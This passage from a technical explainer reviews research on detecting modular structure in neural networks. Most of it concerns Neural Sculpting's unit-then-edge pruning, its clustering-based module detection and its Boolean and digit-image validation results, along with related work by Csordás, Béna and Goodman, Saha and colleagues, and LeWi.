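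The trained networks did not differ significantly from the random ones for three of the six ResNet50 sub-functions: both conditions in the inside-and-touching task, and number in the number-and-touching task. The same three had failed the removal test. The trained and random networks did differ significantly for the other three, and in all the BERT-Small results. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the random networks used mask settings chosen for the trained ones.

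As another control, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to about half of a network's layers and left the rest unmasked. If the mask had created a new operation, the unmasked layers should not have worked with the masked ones. In nearly every case, accuracy dropped only a little. The exception was a large double-addition network with its early layers masked, though a smaller version of that network passed the same test. They also point out that they trained each mask on a sub-task the network could already do, so the easiest way to score well was to keep the weights that already did it.

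### Separate wiring without separate work

Béna and Goodman started with the wiring instead. As in their earlier experiment, they linked two modules and gave each its own digit. Each module had 25 recurrent units. The network had to report one digit if their sum was even and the other if it was odd. Each module could recognise its own digit, so it needed only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit was odd or even.

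Every unit was connected to all the units in its own module, and the researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between modules that were present. The fraction of all connections that lie inside modules is then 1/(1 + p), and subtracting the ½ expected by chance gives Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

Specialisation was measured in three ways: by training a separate classifier to read each digit from a module's activity, by switching off a module and testing which digit's accuracy fell, and by checking whether a module's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. Each result was converted to a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that each of the two modules handles only one digit, and a different one from the other module.

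All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. The formula helps to explain why. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a p of one ninth, or about 69 connections in each direction, which is far more than the modules need to exchange one bit. With a single connection each way, Q is 0.498.

Specialisation depended on more than sparse connections. The modules specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then gave a lot of information about the other. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on module size, appearing when each module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Forcing the modules' output through a narrow layer of five units also increased specialisation.

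Specialisation also changed over time. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. It then stayed level if the images were constant, but kept falling if they were noisy and each time step brought new information. A single measurement at the end of a run would not show these changes. The networks were very small and the task was artificial, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to larger networks.

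### Modules spread across several units

The reverse can also happen, when separable functions are spread over combinations of units. Saha and colleagues test for this at three levels. They start by dividing the network's state, the list of all its units' activities at one moment, into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder.

- **Single units.** Each part is simply a set of units.
- **Rotated subspaces.** Each part is a set of combinations of units, all at right angles to each other. If one unit holds x + y and another holds x − y, neither is specialised, but turning the axes by 45 degrees separates x from y.
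- **General linear subspaces.** The combinations no longer have to be at right angles. If one unit holds x and another holds x + y, no rotation separates them cleanly, but subtracting the first from the second gives y.

The blended AND/OR network needs the most general level. For every row of the truth table, 0.8·a1 − 0.2·(a2 + a3 + a4) equals x1 exactly, and similar sums recover the other inputs. But the inputs' contributions to the hidden layer are not at right angles, so a rotation couldn't completely separate the two pairs.

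To find the parts, Saha and colleagues fit a transformation so that a simple readout can perform task A from one part and task B from another. They then run the network again. At every time step they transform its state, set one part to zero, transform it back and let the network continue. Their double-dissociation index is

min(drop in A without part A, drop in B without part B) − max(drop in B without part A, drop in A without part B),

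or zero if the result is negative. So the index takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the worse of the two side effects.

For example, networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus were about 87% accurate on each. Removing the motion part lowered accuracy by 0.364 on motion and 0.036 on colour. Removing the colour part lowered it by 0.314 on colour and 0.026 on motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

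The main test used recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. The researchers chose two tasks that share no obvious computation: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
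| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, the rotation and the linear map both reveal a separation into modules for these tasks, but removing single units does not. In the softplus networks, removing single units reveals most of the separation. The linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation there, even though every rotation is also a linear map, so small differences in the index probably reflect how well the fitting went.

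The fitting itself could create the separation, because it has so many numbers to adjust, with 32,640 for a rotation of 256 units and 65,536 for a general linear map. The procedure also kept the best version it found during fitting, and the 0.47 for tanh networks is the highest value across all the settings the researchers tried.

Several controls suggest that the map's flexibility alone isn't enough to split tasks. Saha and colleagues also took the best result over all settings for pairs of tasks that do share computations, which a map able to split anything should have split too. The index for those pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

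They also tested the fitted maps directly in ten of the motion-and-colour networks, where the index averaged 0.26. It averaged 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts, and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. These are strong controls, but the researchers did not run them on the 11-task networks that gave 0.37 and 0.47. For those networks, the evidence against an artefact is the failure on overlapping tasks. I would be surprised if random maps did much better in the 11-task networks, but that would be easy to check.

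Removal tests matter because information can be easy to read from a network that doesn't depend on it. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction in the network's state that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A classifier that reads a digit from a module, like the one Béna and Goodman trained, therefore can't establish by itself what the module is for.

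The same caution applies to the results for larger models. Saha and colleagues separated content from style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Single units separated them poorly, and general linear maps usually separated them best. But for these models, they checked only whether similar images or sentences lay close together in the right subspace. They did not remove a subspace and test what the model could still do, so the results do not show that the models use the separated information separately.

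## How does Neural Sculpting prune a network to match its task?

Neural Sculpting removes as many hidden units as it can, then as many edges, and retrains the network after each removal. It keeps a removal only if the retrained network is still as accurate as the original. Patil and colleagues arrived at this procedure after finding that most of the normally trained networks they tested showed neither separate pathways nor reuse.

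### Testing for separate pathways

To test for separate pathways, Patil and colleagues trained networks on a task with two independent halves, like the AND/OR example. They used the complete truth table and added fresh random noise at every step to provide more examples. Each network had to get every noise-free row right.

In the function graph for this task, no path leads from x1 to y3. But a fully connected network has paths from every input to every output, and equally many for each pair. With three hidden layers of 48 units, there are 48³ = 110,592 paths per pair. The researchers therefore measured how strong the paths were. To get the path product from input i to output j, multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path, then add up the results for all the paths between them:

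π(i, j) = the sum, over all paths from i to j, of |w1| × |w2| × … × |wn|

Suppose x1 connects to hidden unit h1 with weight 2 and to h2 with weight 0.1. Unit h1 connects to y1 with weight 3 and to y3 with weight 0.1, and h2 connects to y1 with weight 0.5 and to y3 with weight 3.

- From x1 to y1, the path product is 2 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.05.
- From x1 to y3, it is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5.

x1's link to its own output is about 12 times as strong as its link to y3, even though both hidden units connect to both outputs.

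A whole network has four path products from x1 and x2 to their own outputs and four that cross to the other pair's outputs. Patil and colleagues tested, with a standard statistical test, whether the crossing paths were weaker on average by more than chance would explain. They repeated this for x3 and x4, and a network passed only if both differences were significant. They tried one, two and three hidden layers, with 24, 36 or 48 units in each. The three networks with one hidden layer passed, and the six deeper ones failed.

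With only four values on each side, the test can easily miss a moderate difference, so a network that fails may still have some separation. Passing only requires the crossing paths to be weaker, not close to zero, so a network that passes may not be completely separated.

Rescaling a ReLU unit changes Q and the n-cut but not the path product. Every path through the unit uses one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the scale factors cancel. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a wide range of ReLU networks.

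### Influences that cancel

Because the path product ignores signs, it can count influences that cancel out in the network. The blended AND/OR network is an extreme case. Its path products from x1 are 2.6 and 5.2 to y1 and y2, and 2.4 and 4.8 to y3 and y4, and those from x2 are the same. The averages are 3.9 for a pair's own outputs and 3.6 for the others. This difference is far from significant, so the network would fail the test. Yet changing x1 doesn't affect y3 or y4 in any row of the truth table. A deep network that fails the test may therefore still keep the two pairs' influences separate, even if its connections are mixed.

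Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe the same weakness in Garson's algorithm, an older method that ranks inputs by importance using absolute weight products. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should partly cancel, but the algorithm adds their absolute values. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* tested several such methods on simulated data with known answers. The method that kept the products' signs ranked inputs most accurately, with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, and Garson's algorithm did worst.

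However, keeping the signs wouldn't fully solve the problem in a ReLU network. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The signed products of its two paths are 1 and −1, which add up to zero even though the output depends on x. The two paths can't cancel because they are never active at the same time. As Gonon and colleagues explain, the slope of a ReLU network at a given input is the sum of the signed products over the paths active there. The sum of the absolute products is an upper limit on the size of all these slopes. It can overestimate an input's influence, but if it is zero, the input can't affect the output.

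The exaggeration can be enormous. Gonon and colleagues calculated a sum of about 10³⁰ over all the paths in ResNet18, an image classifier. The sum would have to be around 10 for their guarantee about test error to be useful. After 19 rounds of pruning the smallest weights, it was about 10¹⁷. For the first 11 of those rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the original. Pruning can also rule out cancellation between two influences by removing the edges that carried them.

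### Testing for reuse

For the reuse test, Patil and colleagues designed a task with four inputs and 16 outputs. Three gates each depend on all four inputs. Two more gates take their inputs from those three, and each supplies eight of the outputs.

The test adds up the path products from each hidden unit to all the outputs, then finds the smallest number of units that account for at least 90% of the layer's total. If four units contribute 50%, 42%, 5% and 3%, the count is two, and if 24 units contribute equally, it is 22. A network that matched the function graph would need three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

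In normally trained networks with two hidden layers, the count was close to the full width of the layer, and wider networks had higher counts. The task didn't require such high counts, since a network with hidden layers of only three and two units also learned the function well. So normal training seems to use the available units even when a few would be enough.

A high count doesn't mean that the units do different things. Twelve units could each hold a copy of the same result and jointly pass it on. Unlike the separation test, this test is affected by rescaling, because its paths start at the hidden units and leave out the edges coming into them. The L2 penalty discourages very lopsided scaling, but the exact counts still call for some caution.

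### Scoring the units

To decide which units to remove, Neural Sculpting estimates how much the loss would change if each unit's output became zero. Measuring this exactly would mean running the network again without each unit in turn. The method uses a cheaper estimate called loss sensitivity:

S = |(∂L/∂a) × a|

Here a is the unit's activity, L is the loss on the validation data, and ∂L/∂a is the slope of the loss, or how fast it changes as a changes. The formula comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) sets out. If the slope stayed the same as the activity fell to zero, removing the unit would change the loss by exactly the slope times a. A unit with an activity of 2 and a slope of 0.1 scores 0.2. Another with an activity of 10 and a slope of 0.001 scores 0.01, so it is pruned first, although it is more active. Rescaling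 a ReLU unit doesn't affect its score, because doubling its activity halves the slope.

Activities and slopes vary between examples, so their signed products can cancel out when averaged. In a network that has reached a minimum of the loss, the products for any one unit add up to roughly zero over all the examples, because otherwise scaling that unit's output up or down would lower the loss further. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging prevents this cancellation. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), which used the same kind of score earlier, also notes that the plain average of the slopes tends to zero.

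Evidence on how well these scores work is mixed. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found that first-order estimates agreed well with the true effect of removing a unit and outperformed earlier methods on a range of deep networks. But *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) found that first-order estimates led to poor choices of which units to remove in a small digit classifier with two layers of 50 units. Removing each unit in turn and measuring the result gave a much better ranking. *DADP* (2026) still uses a first-order score, but applies it to edges instead of units. Neural Sculpting has some protection against a bad ranking because it retrains after every cut and undoes any cut that lowers accuracy.

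### The pruning loop

Patil and colleagues prune the units as follows:

1. Train the full network and record its accuracy on the validation data.
2. Score all the hidden units and remove those with the lowest scores. The number to remove, called the step, is a fixed percentage of the original number of units.
3. Retrain the remaining network for as long as the original, with the same learning-rate schedule.
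4. If it matches the original accuracy, keep it and return to step 2.
5. If it doesn't, go back to the last network that did, halve the number of units to remove and return to step 2.
6. Stop when the number to remove falls below one.

Neural Sculpting removes a unit by using a mask to hold all its incoming and outgoing weights at zero. The other weights keep their trained values, so each round of retraining continues from the previous network. The procedure ranks units from all the hidden layers together, which lets it find a different width for each layer.

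For example, take a network with 80 hidden units and a step of 20%, or 16 units. Suppose the network can keep its accuracy with 11 units but no fewer.

| Units to remove | Networks that keep their accuracy | Network that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64, 48, 32 and 16 units left | 0 units left |
| 8 | none | 8 units left |
| 4 | 12 units left | 8 units left |
| 2 | none | 10 units left |
| 1 | 11 units left | 10 units left |

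The same loop then prunes edges from the network with 11 units. This time the score is the absolute value of each edge's weight, so it removes the edges with weights closest to zero first. The loop stops when the step is smaller than one edge.

In the blended AND/OR network, cutting the smallest weights would mix the two input pairs more thoroughly, and only retraining the remaining weights could separate them again. The eight smallest weights are all −0.4, and they cancel the other pair's influence. Without them, unit b1 would equal 1.8·x1 + 1.8·x2 + 1.2·x3 + 1.2·x4 instead of x1 + x2.

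Because the loop stops when accuracy drops, nobody has to decide in advance how sparse the network should be. *PHEW* (2020), an earlier pruning method by Patil and Dovrolis, selects whole paths from input to output before training instead of choosing edges individually. But it needs a target number of weights, which the paper warns may be too low or too high. A sparsity penalty has a similar problem because someone must choose its strength.

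### Why units go first

Patil and colleagues first tried pruning only edges. This was enough for the task with two separate pairs, where the pruned networks passed the test that deeper ordinary networks had failed. Sparsity alone probably doesn't explain this, because cutting edges at random would weaken both kinds of path about equally.

Edge pruning was only partly successful on the reuse task. In most trials, it found the two reused units in the second hidden layer. It also considerably reduced the number of units in the first hidden layer, but not to the three that the function graph requires.

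These three units are harder to find because each needs all four inputs. The researchers suggest that the early rounds of edge pruning remove some edges from every unit, leaving none with enough connections to do such a job. They also point out that edge pruning does not favour using few units. Three units, each with four incoming and two outgoing edges, have 18 edges in total. Six units, each with two incoming edges and one outgoing edge, also have 18 in total, so counting edges gives no reason to prefer the smaller arrangement if both can do the task.

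Pruning units first avoids both problems. It reduces each layer to the width it needs while the remaining units still have all their connections to one another, and only then removes unneeded edges. Networks pruned in this order passed both tests. Passing the reuse test is less surprising, because unit pruning directly reduces the number that the test counts, but it does show that the counts can fall to match the function graph without any loss of accuracy. The success doesn't show which of the two suggested explanations was right, since the new order addresses both.

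These effects are much clearer than the effects of pruning reported in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* and by Lepori and colleagues. Both of those studies used harder tasks, though, and Lepori and colleagues pruned after training, whereas Neural Sculpting retrains the network after every cut and continues until it can remove nothing more.

### What the pruning favours

Within each run, the procedure favours networks with few units, and then those with few edges. It doesn't reward modules themselves, so it favours hierarchically modular networks only when the smallest network for a task has the same structure as the task. The AND/OR task fits this condition well, since the network with separate halves needs fewer than half as many edges as the blended one.

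The assumption can fail when two sub-functions share most of their inputs. Patil and colleagues found that the early hidden units then often formed a single group that served both. They suggest that unit pruning may remove too many units in such cases, because the network needs fewer units when the sub-functions share them. This is a good solution for someone who wants a small network, but it hides the two sub-functions from someone who wants to find them.

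A task's function can also have several graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. This happened in one of the researchers' tasks when each output sub-function supplied only one output. Different pruned networks matched different graphs, and a preference for small networks is no basis for choosing between them.

Even when one structure clearly needs the fewest edges, pruning may not find it. Many unsuccessful runs produced networks that matched a valid function graph with two, four or six more edges than necessary. Because the loop only removes parts of the network, an early cut can lead to a structure with more edges than needed. Low learning rates also tended to leave too many edges, while high learning rates combined with small batches made training unstable. Patil and colleagues therefore used high learning rates with large batches, after comparing settings on four tasks whose structure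 they already knew.

The network also needs enough layers for the task's hierarchy, because pruning can narrow layers but can't add them. If a function graph has more levels than the network, some sub-functions have to merge, and the task may look like one dense block. Someone who doesn't know how many levels a task has would need to try several depths.

The method relies on validation data that cover everything the network should be able to do. The Boolean tasks meet this condition because their validation set is the whole truth table. For tasks with images of digits, the researchers accepted any pruned network that reached 98% or 99% accuracy, depending on the task. Pruning could therefore remove connections that the network used only for rare cases without failing the accuracy check. This would be a problem for people who use pruning to study larger models, because they may be looking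 for unusual behaviour.

### The cost of the search

The step size affects the result, so Patil and colleagues tried 70 combinations for every network. They paired 14 step sizes for units, from 5% to 70% in increments of 5 percentage points, with five for edges, from 0.5% to 2.5% in increments of 0.5. They then chose the pruned network with the fewest edges, which isn't necessarily the one with the fewest units. Unit steps above 40% usually worked best. They attribute this to the repeated halving, which lets later rounds remove fewer units at a time.

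Each combination requires many rounds of retraining, and each round takes as many passes through the data as the original training. A network with four inputs, four outputs and two hidden layers of 24 units has 768 edges. Removing 90% of them by edge pruning alone would take about 180 rounds at 0.5% per round, or 36 at 2.5%. Unit pruning considerably reduces the number of rounds. If it cut both hidden layers to four units, only 48 edges would remain, and edge pruning could remove them all in about 12 rounds, even at 0.5% of the original edges per round.

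Pruning the units once for each unit step and starting all five edge searches from the result can also save work, but one network would still need 14 unit searches and 70 edge searches. The main Boolean experiments used 36 networks for each function graph, with different widths, depths and random seeds, so each graph would need 2,520 edge searches.

The full search is practical for tiny networks. Patil and colleagues ran the Boolean experiments on an ordinary processor, but the digit tasks needed graphics processors. The search would be impractical for a large language model, where even one training run is expensive. In their slides, Patil and colleagues list improving computational efficiency as future work. In the paper, they suggest using neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's layout, to construct modular networks during training.

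## How does Neural Sculpting find modules, and how often is it right?

After pruning, Neural Sculpting looks for modules in the remaining edges. It groups the units within each layer by which later units they can reach, then joins groups in neighbouring layers if nearly all their edges run between them. On four simple Boolean tasks, Patil and colleagues recovered the expected structure in 143 of 144 trials. The method succeeded less often when sub-functions shared inputs or supplied only a few outputs, and it rarely separated the middle layers of a hierarchical task with images.

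### Grouping the units in a layer

For each unit, the method makes a list with one entry for every unit in the later layers. The entry is 1 if a path of remaining edges leads to that later unit, and 0 otherwise. The sizes of the weights don't matter. Patil and colleagues assume that units working on the same sub-function will feed similar later units, so their lists should be similar.

The method compares two lists by their cosine distance:

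distance = 1 − (1s in the same places) / √(1s in the first list × 1s in the second list)

Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with no 1s in common have a distance of 1.

Next comes agglomerative clustering. Every unit starts in its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose units are closest on average. This produces one possible division of the layer for each number of clusters. To choose between them, the method uses the partition score M:

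M = the sum, over all clusters, of (distance inside the cluster) − (distance involving the cluster)²

Both quantities are shares of the total distance between all pairs of units. A pair split between two clusters adds half its distance to each cluster's second quantity. The formula has the same form as Newman's Q, with distances in place of edges. Units in a good cluster are close together, so a more negative score is better.

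For example, a layer might have four units with the lists 1100, 1100, 0011 and 0011. The first two units feed the same two later units, and the last two feed the other two. The distance is 0 between units in the same pair and 1 between units in different pairs, so each unit accounts for a quarter of the total distance.

| Clusters | Partition score M |
|---|---|
| All four together | 1 − 1² = 0 |
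| First pair, second pair | (0 − 0.5²) + (0 − 0.5²) = −0.5 |
| First pair, third unit, fourth unit | (0 − 0.5²) + (0 − 0.25²) + (0 − 0.25²) = −0.375 |
| All four separate | 4 × (0 − 0.25²) = −0.25 |

The method tries every number of clusters from two to one fewer than the number of units, which here means two and three. It chooses two because that has the lower score.

The lists record only where a unit's output goes, so the method can group units that do similar jobs on different inputs. In the extended AND/OR task, y1 and y3 feed one pair of final outputs, and y2 and y4 feed the other. Units holding y1, y3, y2 and y4 would have lists like the four above, so the method would group y1 with y3, even though y1 and y2 come from the same inputs. Units on the border between two levels may also end up in the higher module for this reason.

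The lists are also useless before pruning. In a fully connected network every unit reaches every later unit, so every list contains only 1s and all the distances are 0.

### Layers with one cluster or no clusters

The partition score can't be used to tell whether the units in a layer all belong together or all belong in separate clusters. A single cluster always scores 0, and a division into single units always scores 0 or less, so even slightly uneven connections make complete separation look better.

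For example, the four units in one small layer have the lists 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, so they share no targets. In a second layer, the lists are 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, so any two units share two of their three targets. All the distances are 1 in the first layer and one third in the second. But M uses only shares of the total distance, so each possible division gets the same score in both layers.

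Patil and colleagues therefore added a separability test. If two units reach p and q of the g later units, chance predicts that they will share p × q / g of them. The two count as separable if they share fewer than that. The method runs the test when the best number of clusters is two or one fewer than the number of units, or when the best score is close to zero. It makes two checks:

- In the division with one fewer cluster than units, exactly two units share a cluster. If those two are separable, every unit should be on its own.
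- In the division into two clusters, the method combines the lists within each cluster. If the two clusters are not separable, the whole layer should be one cluster.

In the worked example, the two clusters' combined lists are 1100 and 0011. They share no targets, fewer than the one expected by chance (2 × 2 / 4 = 1), so the clusters stay separate. The two units with the list 1100 share two targets, more than the one expected by chance, so they stay together. The final result is two clusters.

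The test accepts any shortfall, however small. Under its random model, two lists with two 1s out of four would have no 1s in common about 32% of the time, so the worked example alone is weak evidence. The checks can also contradict each other. In the layer with lists such as 1110 and 1101, those two units share two targets where chance predicts 2.25, which suggests complete separation. But combining the layer's four units into two pairs gives 1111 for both pairs, which suggests a single cluster. In such cases, the method keeps the more statistically significant result.

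### Joining clusters across layers

A module usually spans several layers, so the method next compares clusters in neighbouring layers, starting from the inputs. It merges a cluster with one in the next layer if at least a fraction δ of the edges leaving the first cluster go to the second, and at least a fraction δ of the edges entering the second come from the first. Output units join a module if a fraction δ of their incoming edges come from it.

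These conditions also keep a reused sub-function separate from the modules that use it. If a cluster sends half its edges to each of two later clusters, it can't merge with either when δ is above one half, so it remains its own module. Its outgoing edges show which higher modules use its results.

Patil and colleagues set δ to 0.9 for Boolean tasks and 0.6 for tasks with digits. Suppose the four later units in the worked example are all in the next layer and form two clusters. Each pair of units sends all four of its edges to one of these clusters, so both settings give two modules. If pruning leaves one stray edge, making the first unit's list 1110, two clusters still score best within the layer, at −0.45 against −0.37 for three. But only four of the first pair's five edges now go to its own target cluster, and only four of the five edges entering the other target cluster come from the second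 pair. Both fractions are 0.8, so the method still finds two modules with δ at 0.6, but with δ at 0.9 it merges no clusters and finds four modules.

At a threshold of 0.9, a cluster with fewer than ten edges can't have any stray edges. This is reasonable for a Boolean network pruned to its bare minimum, but probably too strict for a network that processes images.

### The four validation tasks

The Boolean experiments started with four function graphs. For each graph, Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials, one for each combination of three widths, three depths and four random seeds. A trial succeeded if the method found modules that matched the sub-functions in the graph. The exact counts are in their slides.

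| Function graph | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Two input-separable sub-functions | 36 of 36 |
| One reused sub-function | 35 of 36 |
| Sub-functions both input-separable and reused | 36 of 36 |
| One densely connected block | 36 of 36 |

The dense block is a useful control because it has no separate sub-functions, so a method that always split networks into modules would fail on it.

These numbers somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Patil and colleagues also used these four graphs to choose its settings. They tried ten combinations of distance measure and clustering rule, each with four ways of choosing the number of clusters. The method succeeded 99% of the time with either the partition score or the silhouette index, whatever the distance measure and clustering rule, but only 49% of the time with the CH or DB index. The researchers chose cosine distance and average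 linkage because they expected them to cope better with noise.

They chose the learning rate and batch size on the same graphs, running four seeds for each setting. The method correctly identified the two input-separable sub-functions in every run, at every setting where the original networks learned the task. Finding the reused sub-function depended much more on the settings. With two hidden layers and a batch size of four, the method found it in none of the four runs at a learning rate of 0.005, in one at 0.01, and in all four at 0.05 and 0.1. But at 0.1 with a batch size of 16, it succeeded in only two of the four. Someone using an unsuitable learning rate on a new task might therefore conclude that the task had no reused parts.

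The score of 35 out of 36 for the reused sub-function also depends on what counts as correct. That function graph has four levels, including the inputs and outputs, but a network with one hidden layer has only three. Patil and colleagues report that such networks produce a single module. One third of the trials used one hidden layer, so the score could reach 35 only if a single module counted as correct for them. This is defensible, since the graph becomes one dense block when it has to fit into three levels. But those trials could only test whether the method gave a sensible answer for a shallow network, not whether it could find the reused sub-function.

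### Reuse and overlapping inputs

The later Boolean experiments are a better test because the researchers had not tuned the settings on most of these graphs. They began with the reused sub-function and varied how many outputs used each of its last two gates, from one to eight. The method found the sub-function more often as more outputs used those gates.

They suggest that a small network gains little from building the shared part when few outputs need it. The edge counts make this plausible. The shared part has at most 18 edges, 12 from the inputs to the first three gates and six from those gates to the next two. That is just over one edge per output with 16 outputs, but nine per output with two. If an arrangement with fewer edges exists, pruning may well find it.

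In another experiment, two sub-functions had four inputs each, and the researchers gradually made them share more of those inputs. They scored separately whether the method sorted the inputs into shared and unshared, found the two output sub-functions in the later layers, and assigned every hidden unit to one of the two.

| Inputs of its own for each sub-function | Shared inputs | Typical result |
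|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Two separate modules |
| 1 | 3 | Inputs sorted correctly, early hidden units often in one module, outputs separate in deeper networks |
| 0 | 4 | One module throughout, or one early module and two later ones |

Success on all three measures fell as the overlap grew, and fell further when each sub-function supplied fewer outputs. Unit pruning may encourage sharing by leaving too few units for two separate pathways.

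Some of these failures are hardly errors, because when two sub-functions use the same four inputs, the function graph has no separate inputs for the method to find. Some of the other networks trained on that task had more worrying structures. In some with two hidden layers, the first hidden layer split into two clusters, one feeding a single output module and the other feeding both. In some with three hidden layers, two early clusters fed an intermediate module that both output modules used. Patil and colleagues could not match these structures to any valid function graph, and they could tell that something was odd only because they knew the task. Someone using the method on an unfamiliar task would get an equally tidy diagram and might believe it.

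### How depth changes the answer

The deepest Boolean task had five levels, again counting the inputs and outputs. Two input-separable sub-functions fed an intermediate one, which fed two output sub-functions. The networks had between one and four hidden layers. In networks with at least as many levels as the graph, the method could find all three kinds of sub-function. In shallower networks, it still found the two input-separable sub-functions, but the intermediate and output sub-functions merged into one module.

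A shallow network doesn't necessarily give a wrong answer, because the same Boolean function has different graphs for different numbers of levels. To measure how often the method recovered the whole hierarchy, Patil and colleagues compared each network with the graph for its own depth. Success again rose with the number of outputs that used each output sub-function.

This is a fair way to test the method, but in practice a network with two hidden layers might show two levels of modules while one with three hidden layers shows three. Both can be correct descriptions of the function, and the method doesn't determine which is more useful. Adding layers until the modules stop changing may help, although each extra depth requires another full round of pruning.

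Even at a fixed depth, Neural Sculpting did not always find the same graph. When several equally small graphs described the same function, two networks with three hidden layers yielded different graphs, and so did two networks with four.

In the unsuccessful trials that ended with a valid but larger graph, the detection steps worked properly, since they described the network that pruning had produced. A trial therefore counts as a failure whether the method misdescribes the network or correctly describes one that computes the function in an unexpected way. Someone who wants to know how a particular network works would care only about the first kind of failure, while someone who wants to know the structure of the task would care about both.

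### Tasks with images of digits

Patil and colleagues then used image tasks. In the first, the network received two handwritten digits side by side and had 20 outputs, ten for each digit. They created 1,000 examples for every combination of the two labels, so knowing one digit gave no information about the other. They trained 36 networks with two to four hidden layers of 392 to 1,568 units each.

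The method found two completely separate modules in 31 of the 36 trials (another version of the paper gives 33). This is strong evidence that the modules are separate in function as well as structure, because changing one image can't affect the other image's outputs if no path leads to them. The separation is also much cleaner than any in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, where a large share of the connection weight still crossed between groups after pruning. But the two halves of this task are unrelated, which makes it about as easy to divide as an image task can be.

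The second image task was hierarchical and used only the digits 0 to 7, each of which can be written with three bits. The network had to compute three Boolean functions of those bits without being told which digits the images showed. An ideal modular solution would recognise each image separately and then combine the results in three output modules. The researchers again scored three parts of the answer.

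- **The three output modules.** The method usually found these.
- **The two modules for the separate images.** Shallower networks failed to show these, and all the early units fell into one cluster. Deeper networks usually showed them.
- **The middle layers.** The units there should have belonged either to an image module or to an output module. They rarely did, even in the deepest networks. One or two whole layers usually formed a single cluster instead.

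The hierarchy should be clearest in the middle layers, where the network should have finished recognising the digits and be about to combine them. Patil and colleagues suggest that units in these layers learn representations needed to approximate the two digits, and that even their deepest networks may have had too few layers to show the structure.

The way the method compares units may also explain this. If each output function uses both digits, units for both digits must reach the same outputs. By the middle layers, few units remain between them and the outputs, so their lists may look alike even if each unit depends on only one image. Comparing the units' incoming connections as well would be an easy check.

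Modules may also be spread across combinations of units, so that no clustering of whole units could separate them, as in some of the networks that Saha and colleagues studied. Neural Sculpting would miss such modules because it puts every unit into exactly one cluster. Unit pruning might even make them more common, because each unit in a network with few units is more likely to serve several purposes.

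### Settings for an unknown task

For the digit experiments, the researchers lowered δ from the 0.9 used in the Boolean experiments to 0.6, and the partition score that triggers the separability test from −0.2 to −0.3. They set both thresholds by hand.

The threshold for the partition score is somewhat arbitrary, because the best possible score depends on the number of clusters. A layer that divides perfectly into k equal clusters scores −1/k, which is −0.5 for two clusters, −0.25 for four and −0.17 for six. Six perfect clusters therefore trigger the separability test at a threshold of −0.2, and even four do at −0.3. The test doesn't change perfect clusters, but in messier layers the extra checks could replace a good division with a single cluster or with none.

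The merging threshold probably matters more. Changing δ from 0.9 to 0.6 can halve the number of modules found in the same network, as it did in the worked example with the stray edge. In these experiments, the researchers knew how many modules to expect. When a task's structure is unknown, it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with several thresholds and seeds and trust only the modules that keep appearing. This would help rule out modules that appear by accident, but not a bias that affects every run, such as the pressure to share units between overlapping sub-functions.

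The Boolean experiments also evaluated modules by comparing the wiring with a known graph, without removing a module to see which outputs got worse. If no path connects two modules, the wiring shows that neither can affect the other. But when one module feeds another, as happens in any hierarchy, the wiring shows only that the first could affect the second. A module in the right place might still compute something different from the sub-function in the graph, which removing the module or reading out its intermediate results could reveal.

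### Later work

In their slides, Patil and colleagues list larger models and datasets as future work, but later research by members of the team has gone in other directions. *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization* (Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis, 2025) starts from a known structure and builds it into the network. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the discovery problem, and it makes a more modest claim about what such methods can recover.

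A function can have several valid graphs, so Zhou and colleagues treat the graph behind a task as a reference and don't require the network to recover it. Their method, LeWi, gives every unit a position in a space with few dimensions, usually three. A unit connects to a unit in the next layer only if the two are within a fixed distance, and training adjusts the positions and the weights together.

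The procedure for extracting a graph from a trained network groups units by position and links two groups if more than half of the possible connections between them are active. Each group is then matched to one of the intermediate values in the reference graph, and the edges of the two graphs are compared. The F1 score combines precision (the share of extracted edges that are in the reference graph) with recall (the share of the reference graph's edges that were extracted), and is 1 for a perfect match.

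For edges that start at intermediate values, the average F1 across four kinds of task was 0.473, so much of the structure didn't match. Precision was higher than recall, meaning the extracted graphs missed real edges more often than they included false ones. Over all edges, including those from the inputs, trained networks scored on average more than three times as high as untrained or randomised ones, so the agreement is far better than chance.

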